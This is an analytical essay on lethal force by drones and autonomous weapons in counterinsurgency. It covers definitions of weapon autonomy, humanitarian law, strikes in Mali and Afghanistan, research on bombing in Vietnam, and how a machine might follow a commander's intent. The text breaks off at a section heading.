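# Lethal Force by Unmanned and Semi-Autonomous Systems in Counterinsurgency, and Its Alignment with Commanders' Intent

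## Insurgency, armed unmanned systems and the decision to fire

An armed unmanned system is an armed aircraft, vehicle or boat with no crew on board. Governments have used such systems against insurgents since 2001. Most have been remotely piloted drones, but some weapons can now find a target and fire on it without anyone approving the shot. This ability is hard to use well in counterinsurgency because an attack can be lawful and hit the right person but still damage the campaign, which is about who governs the people living around the target. Whether a machine could use lethal force when, where, how and against whom its commanders intend therefore depends on politics as well as on sensors and software.

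### What the two sides fight over

The main American counterinsurgency manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2014), defines an insurgency as organised subversion and violence used to "seize, nullify, or challenge political control of a region". The 2006 edition defined it more narrowly, as a movement that aims to overthrow a constituted government, a difference the Federation of American Scientists noted when the new edition came out. The 2014 definition also covers a group that wants to control only one valley, or only to keep the police off a smuggling route.

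Insurgents usually start out weaker than the state, and they live among civilians mainly because an army with aircraft and artillery would destroy them in open country. In a village they can also get food, money, recruits and warning of the next patrol. Many of them are from the village and farm by day. Some of their neighbours help willingly and some out of fear. Fighters' clothes, motorcycles and tools are mostly the same as farmers', so they look like everyone else, both in person and on camera.

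Counterinsurgency is the military, political and economic action that a government and its allies take to defeat an insurgency. The Army manual treats control and legitimacy as central, and defines legitimacy as a society's acceptance of an authority. Every government rules by some mix of consent and coercion, but consent takes far fewer resources to maintain because people who think the rules are right mostly follow them without being forced. Success may therefore depend less on beating the armed fighters than on getting residents to accept the state's institutions. The manual's direct approach has five stages: soldiers prepare an area, clear out the fighters, stay to keep them from returning, help to build local government, and hand over control. This is American doctrine, and many other governments rely much more on coercion when they fight insurgents.

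Soldiers divide counterinsurgency work into three levels. At the tactical level, a patrol finds a bomb under a road and removes it. At the operational level, several units spend a season keeping a district's roads open so that police, traders and officials can get in. At the strategic level, the government wants most people in the district to accept its rule and keep accepting it after any foreign troops leave. The manual warns that tactical actions in a counterinsurgency often have strategic effects, so one burst of fire at a roadside can matter to people far away.

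### One engagement, from detection to assessment

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target or target group. Suppose a drone is circling over a district where insurgents have been attacking checkpoints, and a pickup truck below has something long behind the cab.

First, a person or a program has to notice the truck. Software is good at this, and its performance does not drop six hours into a night watch as a person's does. The next step is to identify what the truck is carrying and whose side it is on. A trained classifier can often tell a heavy machine gun from a load of pipes by its shape. The picture seldom shows whether the gun belongs to insurgents or to a militia on the government's side. That information tends to come from informants, intercepted calls or a unit that knows where its own vehicles are. Meanwhile the drone has to keep the truck in view, which software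 also does well until the truck drives under trees.

The next step is selection, the decision to attack this particular truck. The checks before firing include whether the law and the unit's orders permit the attack, who else is nearby, which weapon would harm them least, and whether to wait. Software can estimate how far the fragments will fly, but that is a different sort of task from weighing the danger to a family in the next courtyard against the value of destroying one machine gun. Once fired, a missile may steer itself to the truck.

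The last step is to assess what the weapon hit, whom it hurt and whether to fire again. A machine can compare images from before and after the strike, but it will usually miss people killed under a roof. A count of those deaths often comes from a clinic days later.

A machine can perform some version of every step, though not equally well. In American practice, a person still starts the sequence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to describe a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

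### Who does which step

The usual English terms come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. They are defined almost entirely by who selects the target.

A *remotely operated* system is one that an operator actively controls from elsewhere. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator monitors and can stop, in principle before it does unacceptable damage.

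| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Person, often with software | Software or person | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Software may propose | Software | Software |
| Select the target | Person | Person | Software; a person can veto | Software |
| Fire and guide | Person | Software may time the shot and home in | Software; a person can stop it | Software |
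| Assess | Person | Usually a person | Either | Either |

The columns simplify a little. "Remotely operated" describes how somebody controls the platform, while the other terms describe the weapon, so a remotely flown aircraft can carry a semi-autonomous missile. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that a person decides what to attack. The important feature of an autonomous weapon is that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Such a weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out.

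The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can blur when the target moves. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as one model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the directive, gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator selected those tanks. The operator may have already chosen these very vehicles, but software, rather than a person, is now deciding which tanks belonged to the formation.

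The tank example becomes harder in a counterinsurgency, where the group might instead be ten armed men on motorcycles who split up at a crossroads. A tank is still recognizable after it leaves its formation, but a man who rides into a market is hard to tell from any other motorcyclist. Unless a sensor has kept him in view the whole way, matching him to the original group is guesswork.

Missiles that pick up their target only after launch also blur the border. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. That assumption is reasonable for a lone warship but not for a target on a village road. A weapon's category can also depend on a setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. The company has marketed them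 as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target. An order or a software update could change that without altering the hardware, which is one reason outsiders find it so hard to tell from wreckage or video which category of weapon made an attack.

### Law and orders

All of these weapons come under the same international humanitarian law as a rifle does.

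*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Insurgents rarely wear uniforms, so most of the difficulty is in judging whether a civilian is directly participating. A farmer does not become a target by liking the insurgents or selling them bread.

*Proportionality* bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker knew, or should have known, at the time. The rule contains no number or formula for deciding what is excessive.

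*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that put fewer people at risk, giving warning when circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Waiting for the truck to leave the market before firing is one example.

*Rules of engagement* are orders that specify when, where, against whom and how a force may fire. They may be stricter than the law and can change from week to week, so a lawful shot may break them. They often require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is one the force may lawfully attack. A shot that satisfies both the law and the rules can still go against the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose.

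### What armies have fielded

The United States put Hellfire missiles on the Predator, a slow reconnaissance drone, and began using the armed drone in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001. The larger Reaper followed in 2007 with a heavier load. A pilot and a sensor operator, often on a base in the United States, fly each aircraft over a satellite link, and people choose the targets. The Army also armed a ground robot called SWORDS, a tracked bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top, and sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier steered the robot and controlled its gun remotely. There seems to be no public record of one firing in combat.

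Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area, detects an enemy radar by its emissions and dives into it. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Harpy's targets are easy to identify because engineers can store the signals of air-defence radars in a library, but insurgents have no equivalent signal.

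Libya is the most cited case. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons by the Libyan government's side, which had sent the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. Even without a data link, the drone could have been semi-autonomous, because an operator could have picked the target before the connection ended.

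The V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, is a stronger candidate. It can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. This description comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The V2U is also used against a regular army, not insurgents.

In the recent record, unmanned systems used against insurgents are mostly remotely controlled, and Mali is one of the better-documented cases. The Sentry's *Who Is Responsible for Mali’s Air War?* (2026) reports that Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones arrived there in December 2022 and the heavier Akıncı in 2024. The army presents its strikes on national television as precise attacks on terrorists. For *A Recurring Pattern*, an investigation by Bellingcat and Jeune Afrique, Vandermeersch (2026) checked more than a dozen of these strikes against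 satellite images and other footage. One, on 8 July 2025, hit what the army called a terrorist supply vehicle in the town of Zouera. The drone's own video shows a person walking near the vehicle before the explosion and a structure beside it catching fire. Médecins Sans Frontières reported four dead, three of them young girls. Yvan Guichaoua, a conflict researcher whom Vandermeersch interviewed, sees a pattern of "guilt by location", in which people become targets because of where they are.

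A strike in October 2026 shows how much can depend on one visual clue. ABC News' *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports two accounts of it. The army said it had hit terrorists near the Mauritanian border who had hidden their motorcycles away from their meeting place. A local rights official replied that the bombs had struck two tents and killed 13 sleeping people, including women and children, and that the motorcycles belonged to a civilian Tuareg family. The Associated Press could not immediately verify photographs posted by a separatist group. The two accounts disagree about whether the motorcycles belonged to terrorists or civilians, and a sharper camera would not have done much to settle that question.

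Sometimes several machines share the steps of an engagement. The Sentry describes a drone that circled for half an hour over Hassi Sidi, a desert stopping place, on the night of 18 May 2026. After midnight, a jet bombed the men sleeping there and killed at least five. If the drone was there to find the target, as the sequence suggests, it carried out part of the engagement without firing.

Insurgents now have armed drones too. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites figures from ACLED, a project that records political violence, showing that JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, made fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. Its first strikes with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using the drone's live camera feed, came in February 2025 against army posts at Djibo in Burkina Faso. Reuters'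 *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) connects the methods to the war in Ukraine. The spread of these drones may indirectly matter for autonomy, because an army that faces them has a reason to jam radio links, and a jammed link is the main practical argument for letting a machine finish an attack alone.

Fewer figures are available for other conflicts. In Myanmar, the army has fought a broad armed resistance since its 2021 coup. Resistance groups adopted bomb-dropping commercial drones early, and the army has since expanded its own fleet. Thurston's *Half-Formed Thoughts on Air Power and Its Limitations* cites an Al Jazeera count of more than 1,000 drone strikes in Sudan since 2023, nearly three quarters of them by the army, but that war is closer to a fight between two armies than to an insurgency. Thurston had seen no similar count for the central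 Sahel.

A TB2's crew picks the target from a ground station, and a pilot flies a first-person-view drone until it hits something, so neither is an autonomous weapon when used this way. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, so outsiders may have failed to recognise some autonomous attacks. Still, there seems to be no well-documented case of an army using an autonomous weapon against insurgents in a populated district. Arguments about how one would behave there therefore have to be based on remote-control strikes, tests and designs.

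### Three people digging beside a road

In a hypothetical case, a company of soldiers has left a tracked robot on a rise above a dirt road outside a village. It has a thermal camera, a machine gun and a radio link to the company's post that sometimes drops out. A little after one in the morning, the camera detects three people digging at the roadside about four hundred metres away. A plastic jerrycan stands next to them.

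The three people digging beside the road at night may be burying a bomb. Insurgents often put explosives under roads, often at night, and a jerrycan makes a good container. But the three may also be clearing the irrigation ditch that runs along this verge. In dry country, a farmer whose turn for the water comes at night has to open the channel then, and farmers own jerrycans too. The thermal image shows three warm bodies, their tools and the rhythm of their work, all of which fit either explanation.

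If the robot is remotely operated, a soldier at the post looks at the picture and decides whether to fire. A semi-autonomous robot could pick out the three, alert the soldier and hold its aim, but would fire only if the soldier selected them. Under operator supervision, the software would select them itself, and the soldier would have whatever seconds remained to stop it. A fully autonomous robot would need nobody at the post. The three may finish and walk off in different directions while someone is still deciding, just as the tanks dispersed.

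Some of the information needed to decide is not in the picture. A sergeant may know that the company dug up a bomb at this spot last month, or an interpreter may have heard that the water turns changed this week. Instead of shooting, the soldiers could have the robot keep watching, or switch on a light or a loudspeaker. They could also walk down, or mark the place and send engineers at daybreak. The Federation of American Scientists headed its notice of the Army manual with the line that, without accurate and predictive intelligence, "it is often better to not act than to act." But a patrol is due on the road at first light, and if there is a bomb and nobody warns the driver, he will drive over it.

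## How killing affects a counterinsurgency campaign

If the three people at the roadside were burying a bomb and the robot shot them, the attack would succeed tactically, because the patrol would get through safely in the morning. Its effect on the campaign would depend on whether, in the following months, the dead men's brothers joined the insurgents, neighbours who used to report bombs stopped calling, and the police could now use the road to reach the village. Commanders and scholars have argued since at least the Vietnam War about which of these effects usually outweighs the others.

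### The argument for restraint

The American Army manual emphasizes legitimacy. By that standard, a strike that kills a fighter but convinces his village that the government is dangerous makes the village harder to govern.

General Stanley McChrystal turned this reasoning into orders in 2009, when he took over the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan. In a letter to his troops (Small Wars Journal, *General McChrystal's Initial Guidance*, 2009), he defined success as the Afghan people's freedom to choose their future without coercion by extremists or abuse by their government. His tactical directive followed on 1 July, when civilian deaths were already a political problem. The Washington Times (2009) reported a United Nations count of 800 civilian casualties between January and May.

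The directive chiefly warned that the coalition could win its fights with the Taliban and still lose the war if it caused civilian casualties and excessive damage that turned people against it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive Re-emphasizes Protecting Afghan Civilians*, officials kept the text general because nobody could foresee every situation in a counterinsurgency.

On 26 August McChrystal added broader guidance, which ISAF's *International Security Assistance Force Commander Issues Counterinsurgency Guidance* (2009) summarized as gaining the population's support instead of destroying the enemy. He wrote that the insurgents' supply of fighters was "effectively endless", and that eight years of individually successful attacks had led to more violence. *McChrystal Defines The Mission* (2009) quotes his conclusion that the "math works against an attrition mindset."

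McChrystal considered the effect of killing two insurgents out of ten. Subtraction leaves eight, but some relatives and friends of the dead may now want to fight. If each death leads *r* people to join, the group then has 10 − 2 + 2*r* members, which is ten when *r* is one and twelve when *r* is two. American planners in Vietnam had hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the insurgents' deaths and defections exceeded their new recruits, as Dell and Querubin explain in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017).

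The sum only illustrates a worry, because nobody knows *r* in advance and it probably varies a great deal. It may be close to zero when the person killed is an outsider who has been robbing the village, and high when he is a farmer whom everyone knew. The sum also counts only fighters, so it leaves out the shopkeeper who never picks up a gun but stops telling soldiers where the bombs are.

### What restraint can cost

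Restraint also puts soldiers at risk. A platoon under fire from a walled compound may have no way out except an air strike, and an order that makes the strike harder to get can lead to soldiers' deaths. The U.S. Air Force reported that the 2009 directive did not stop commanders from protecting troops in direct combat. But a nervous junior officer may apply such an order more strictly than the general who issued it intended.

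General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, seems to have thought this was happening. He replaced the directive in August 2010, and ISAF (2010) published the unclassified parts. Petraeus stressed the right of self-defence and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. But he kept the main rule that a commander had to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike, and had to hold fire if unable to assess the risk. The details of the two exceptions are secret, but they concern danger to coalition and Afghan forces. Petraeus also repeated the strategic argument that every Afghan civilian death weakened the coalition's cause. His successor, General John Allen, was the third commander in a row to issue such an order when he revised the directive in November 2011, according to ISAF (2011).

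Restraint may also endanger villagers. Insurgents who have little to fear from soldiers can collect money at gunpoint and kill anyone who works for the state. A villager may prefer the government and still obey the insurgents who will come to his door that night. McChrystal did not dispute this. In his 2009 assessment for ISAF, he warned that doubts about the coalition's resolve made Afghans reluctant to side against the insurgents. Petraeus wrote that protecting the population "does require killing, capturing, or turning the insurgents." By August 2010 insurgents were killing more civilians than before, according to United Nations data that ISAF (2010) said matched its own. The rise fits the objection, but the figures don't show that restraint caused it, because American troop numbers were also growing that year, and with them the amount of fighting.

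Some advocates of force go further and argue that fear discourages insurgency. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, told him that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by increasing the harm to those who waged it. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, wanted peasants to believe the government was bound to win. In terms of McChrystal's sum, both men expected *r* to be negative because each death would persuade other people to quit or never to join.

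### Evidence from Chechnya, Afghanistan and Iraq

These arguments are hard to test because armies attack places where insurgents are already strong. If bombed villages are more violent than others, the bombing may have caused the violence, or the army may have bombed them because they were already violent. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which people came under fire almost at random.

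Russian artillery fire in Chechnya provided a natural experiment. Lyall (2009) compared the change in insurgent attacks in shelled villages with the change in villages that were not shelled. He treated the shelling as nearly random because the gunners were often drunk and had orders to fire at random intervals. According to Dell and Querubin's summary, attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages, which is evidence against the claim that indiscriminate force always backfires. Fewer attacks might satisfy a government that wants only quiet, but they do not show that anyone accepted Russian rule, since attacks from a village may drop because the residents are terrified or because the fighters have moved.

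Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) found more insurgent violence in Afghanistan after counterinsurgents had caused civilian casualties, over a period of six weeks to six months, but found no such link in Iraq. The Afghan finding is an association, so something else, such as a planned offensive, could have raised both the casualties and the later attacks. The Iraqi result does not rule out a quicker reaction that faded within six weeks.

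Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) measured Afghan attitudes instead, with a survey experiment. People harmed by the American-backed side became more favourable to the Taliban and less favourable to the government, but harm by the Taliban did not produce an equal shift in the other direction. This suggests that the coalition lost more support by harming people than the Taliban did, which is an argument for restraint. It also means that a coalition can't rely on insurgent brutality to win people over. Petraeus claimed in his directive that support for the insurgency had fallen in various areas as insurgents killed more civilians, but the published text gives no figures. The survey's main limit is that it measured attitudes rather than actions, and a man who tells an interviewer that he sympathises with the Taliban may never help them.

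Critics of restraint can also cite research suggesting that aid needs some security before it can help. In a randomised experiment, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2012) found that Afghanistan's largest development programme improved security and people's attitudes to the government, but only in regions that were already fairly secure.

### How a computer graded Vietnamese hamlets

The most detailed evidence comes from Vietnam, where the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of the South. Dell and Querubin could estimate the effects of the bombing because of a small quirk in a computer program.

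In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded hamlets, the settlements that make up a village, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first American district advisers used their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that their grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the government hired a consulting firm to design an objective measure. From July 1969, advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and most quarterly, such as whether insurgents had attacked, whether the village government collected taxes and whether residents could get manufactured goods.

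A mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. It divided most of the questions into 19 groups and began each group by treating all five grades as equally likely. It then applied Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(grade | answer) = P(answer | grade) × P(grade) ÷ P(answer)

Suppose advisers would give a certain answer for 80% of A hamlets but only 20% of E hamlets. After that answer, A becomes four times as likely as E. The computer repeated this calculation for every question in the group to get a probability for each grade.

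Next the program gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one for an E, and calculated the expected score. A hamlet with a 60% chance of being an A and a 40% chance of being a B scored 4.6. The program then rounded to the nearest whole number, so 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5. Finally it merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. To merge two, it took the average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4.

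The inputs were less reliable than the procedure suggests. The probabilities linking answers to grades came partly from a survey of field officers, whose estimates varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

Air strike planners received each hamlet's final security grade. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders scheduled most strikes in advance under a quota. Planners considered hamlet security, friendly troop positions and enemy movements when choosing where to send the weekly missions. They never saw the unrounded scores, which the computer neither printed nor saved, so two hamlets with almost identical answers could appear to them with different grades.

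### Hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold

Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from the original answers, which had survived on computer tapes subpoenaed in a lawsuit against IBM, and from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. This let them compare hamlets that had just missed a better grade with hamlets that had just achieved one. Their main sample has about 12,200 hamlets, each of which enters the first time its score came close to a threshold.

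Falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery fire near homes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28%. Near the line between A and B, the best B hamlets had about a 10% chance of a strike in a given month, and the worst A hamlets about 5%. Near the line between D and E, the chances were almost 75% for the best E hamlets and 55% for the worst D hamlets. There was no jump between C and D.

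A few checks suggest that the rounding caused these differences. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had looked alike beforehand. During a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, and the thresholds had no effect on later bombing. Ground troops did not immediately change their movements in response to a grade, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of fire from the air.

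To get from the threshold to the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin in essence divided one jump by another:

effect of bombing = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in bombing

For the presence of a village guerrilla squad of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, this gives 1.03. The average hamlet was bombed in 26% of months between its grading and the American withdrawal. Multiplying the two gives 0.27, so going from no bombing to average bombing raised the chance of an active squad by 27 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for other outcomes.

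| Outcome | Average | Change with average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Viet Cong extort money from residents | 27% | +23 points |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
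| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads are the most relevant to McChrystal's calculation because their members were part-time fighters from the village itself. If bombing had only moved existing units from one place to another, these local squads should not have grown. Nearby hamlets did not become noticeably safer. There was also no large-scale flight to the cities, which some American strategists had wanted because people there were easier to control.

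Grievance is the most likely explanation. A common American bomber, the F-105, put only half of its bombs within 447 feet of the target, accurate enough to hit a village but not a particular person in it. Economic damage was smaller and came later than the change in security, though the data are too noisy to rule it out as a cause. Much of the evidence for grievance comes from interviews and memoirs, because the threshold shows that bombing changed behaviour but not what people were thinking.

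The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error for the guerrilla squad estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points. The estimated increase in attacks is even less certain and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The advisers who graded the hamlets also reported many of the outcomes, and they might have shaded their answers to justify the bombing or make it look successful. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in military records and opinion surveys, but the surveys reached few of the relevant hamlets.

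The most important limit for unmanned weapons is that the results apply only to strikes that happened because of a hamlet's grade, when planners had little else to go on. Planners with detailed intelligence on a senior commander would have bombed his hamlet whatever its grade. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about bombing near homes on little information, but very little about a missile that hits one correctly identified man on an empty road.

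Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) had reached a similar conclusion using the same grading system. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011), they followed hamlets bombed in September 1969 and found that insurgent activity was higher afterwards, through November. To separate cause from effect, they predicted the September bombing from insurgent activity in July and August. Dell and Querubin object that a hamlet full of insurgents in July would probably have had plenty in October even without bombing. The objection seems worth raising, and it is why the rounding threshold is so useful.

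### Soldiers who stayed in the village

Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of the border between two military regions of South Vietnam. The Marines commanded the northernmost region, and the Army commanded the one just to its south. The Army relied on search-and-destroy raids and heavy firepower. The Marines put small units into villages to work with local forces, used less firepower, and built schools and clinics.

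Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border, an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less likely on the Marines' side, and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. The Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides. In surveys over a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, and they also had more confidence in the South Vietnamese government.

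The two services also differed in other ways. For example, Army officers usually spent only six months of a one-year tour in combat posts, while Marine officers could spend all of it there. Since only 13 surveyed hamlets lay close to the border, the opinion results depend on comparing places up to 100 kilometres from it, which may differ for many reasons.

Even if the difference in strategy caused the whole gap, that would not show that restraint alone works. The Marines used less firepower, but they also stayed in the village at night, so their restraint did not leave residents at the insurgents' mercy. An armed drone can hold its fire as well as a Marine can, but it can't run a clinic or train the local militia, and residents are unlikely to tell it who planted a bomb.

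### Whether remote killing adds to the resentment

David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum have argued that killing people with remote machines causes more resentment than the deaths alone would. This is plausible, because people may think it cowardly to kill from a distance at no risk, and a drone that circles for hours frightens people below, including those it will never attack. If the argument is right, an army could pick its targets perfectly and still lose support because it killed them remotely.

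The Vietnamese results show that a backlash can occur without remote machines, because crews flew those bombers. They can't show whether a drone would have made things worse. The Afghan survey experiment can't show this either. It suggests that people care a good deal about which side hurt them, which is a separate matter from whether they care about the weapon used.

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) and Rigterink (2021) reach different results about how American drone strikes in Pakistan affected militant violence. Even if they agreed, comparing places or periods with and without strikes would not isolate the effect of using a drone. It would combine that effect with those of killing militants, killing bystanders and having a foreign government order the attack. Dell and Querubin cite Bureau of Investigative Journalism data in which civilians made up a quarter of the people killed by these strikes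 after 2004. Those deaths are enough to explain a lot of anger, even if people had no particular dislike of drones.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries at peace, including the United States, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI that differed in whether they were lethal and how autonomous they were. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Principled objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for opinions about that use.

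Many of these respondents disliked the idea of a machine that kills on its own, but they were judging a policy, mostly one that their own governments might adopt, and none of them lived under the drones. A villager whose cousin has just been killed may care intensely that no human made the decision, or may care only about the death. To find out, researchers would have to survey people in places where such attacks happen, describing the same attack to each person and changing only the weapon. Even that survey would measure what people say, not whether they join an armed group.

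The claim is therefore unresolved. An army that took it seriously would have reason to worry about autonomous weapons in particular, but the evidence so far gives it much stronger reason to worry about whom those weapons hit.

### What a weapon would need to know, and when it could know it

A machine that fired only when the shot would help the campaign would need an estimate of *r* for the particular person targeted. That requires information about who his relatives are, whether his neighbours fear him or depend on him, and whom they would blame for his death. The machine would also need a prediction of what would happen after the killing. Killing a man who extorts money from a village may do some good if police arrive the next day, but may do nothing if his deputy takes over. Hardly any of this information is visible from the air. Local officials and interpreters know some of it, but only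 the family knows other parts.

The machine would then need to check whether its estimate was right, which takes longer than checking whether the missile hit. In Afghanistan, the extra violence after civilian casualties built up over six weeks to six months. In Vietnam, security had worsened by the quarter after the bombing, but the damage to schools and village government showed up only in averages over the whole period until the Americans left. A system that judged its strikes by the next month's attacks could easily miss most of the harm.

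A weapon would also have trouble connecting any result to a particular shot. A village may turn against the government because of a strike, a corrupt policeman, a bad harvest or all three. Dell and Querubin needed thousands of hamlets and a lucky accident of rounding to detect an *average* effect, decades later and with wide margins of error. A weapon assessing one strike on one road would have no comparable evidence.

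Late information can also do damage when a targeting system keeps using it. In Vietnam, bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next security score, and the lower score made more bombing likely. Nobody designed this loop, but the program measured insecurity without recording whether American bombs had caused it, so a hamlet that turned hostile because of an air strike looked the same as one that had always been hostile. Software that learned from similar data would have the same problem and could repeat the cycle much faster than the planners did.

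The planners repeated this cycle about four times a year. Most of the answers used to grade a hamlet reached the computer only at the end of a quarter, so if a strike in the first week of January turned a hamlet against the government, its new grade would not have affected missions until April.

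## Commander's intent and what a machine would need to follow it

The planners who bombed hamlets with low grades in Vietnam were following their procedure, but they made the war harder to win. Armies try to prevent this by telling subordinates what an operation is for as well as what to do. American officers call this purpose the commander's intent, and they expect soldiers to depart from a plan that no longer serves it. A machine that used force as its commanders intend would have to do something similar, while knowing much less than a soldier does about what they meant.

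### What an intent contains

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired military end state. The Army War College article *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* treats this publication as current doctrine. The intent should let subordinates achieve the result without further orders when the plan no longer fits the situation. The commander writes it personally, keeps it to a brief paragraph, and delivers it face to face where possible so that subordinates can ask what it means. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without looking at the order.

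For the company guarding the road outside the village, the intent might be that villagers and officials can use the road safely, so that people deal with the government instead of the insurgents. The company would have to find bombs before traffic reaches them and keep the market open. By the end of the season, traders and police should be driving by day without an escort, and residents should be reporting bombs.

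An *order* assigns a task, such as watching this stretch of road from dusk until dawn. It normally includes the intent, along with details such as timings and supplies. *Rules of engagement* might permit soldiers to shoot anyone the company has positively identified as planting a bomb, but they don't require it. A *legal limit*, such as the ban on attacking civilians, binds the commander too, who can't waive it. The intent helps a soldier choose among the actions that the rules and the law allow, but it can't add to them. A soldier who thinks the purpose calls for shooting an unidentified man still isn't permitted to do so.

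### Leaving the plan to serve its purpose

*Mission command* is the U.S. Army's term for letting subordinates make decisions within the commander's intent. Commanders state the result they want and leave the method to their subordinates. The reasoning is that no plan can cover everything, and a lieutenant on the spot often understands the situation better than a general.

Suppose a platoon has orders to watch a road, and its lieutenant learns that insurgents have started mining a goat track that villagers take when the road seems dangerous. Staying on the road would obey the order, but moving half the platoon to the track would serve the order's purpose. Under mission command, the lieutenant has a duty to take that kind of initiative.

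The idea comes from Prussia, where reformers wanted officers to respond to what they saw even if that meant violating earlier instructions. The U.S. Army also cites a letter that Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. He had worked out how his own campaign should help theirs.

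Grant could write so little partly because the two men had fought together for two years. Most officers need long schooling and many exercises to understand each other that well. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and warns that shared understanding is perishable. Commanders deciding how much freedom to give subordinates should also consider legal and ethical ambiguity, which is usually high in a counterinsurgency.

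Even trained people often fall short of the doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". He said that for some of them, what happened was very different from what should have happened.

A machine would probably have more trouble with the background to a commander's intent than with its language. A current language model could most likely restate the company's paragraph and list several innocent reasons for digging at night. But the sergeant may also know that a farmer beside this ditch reported two bombs last month, and that the company commander would hate to lose him. Nobody wrote this into the intent because everyone in the company already knew it. To follow the intent as well as the sergeant does, the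 robot would need such facts and some way to recognise when its order no longer fits.

### How a system can obey and still fail

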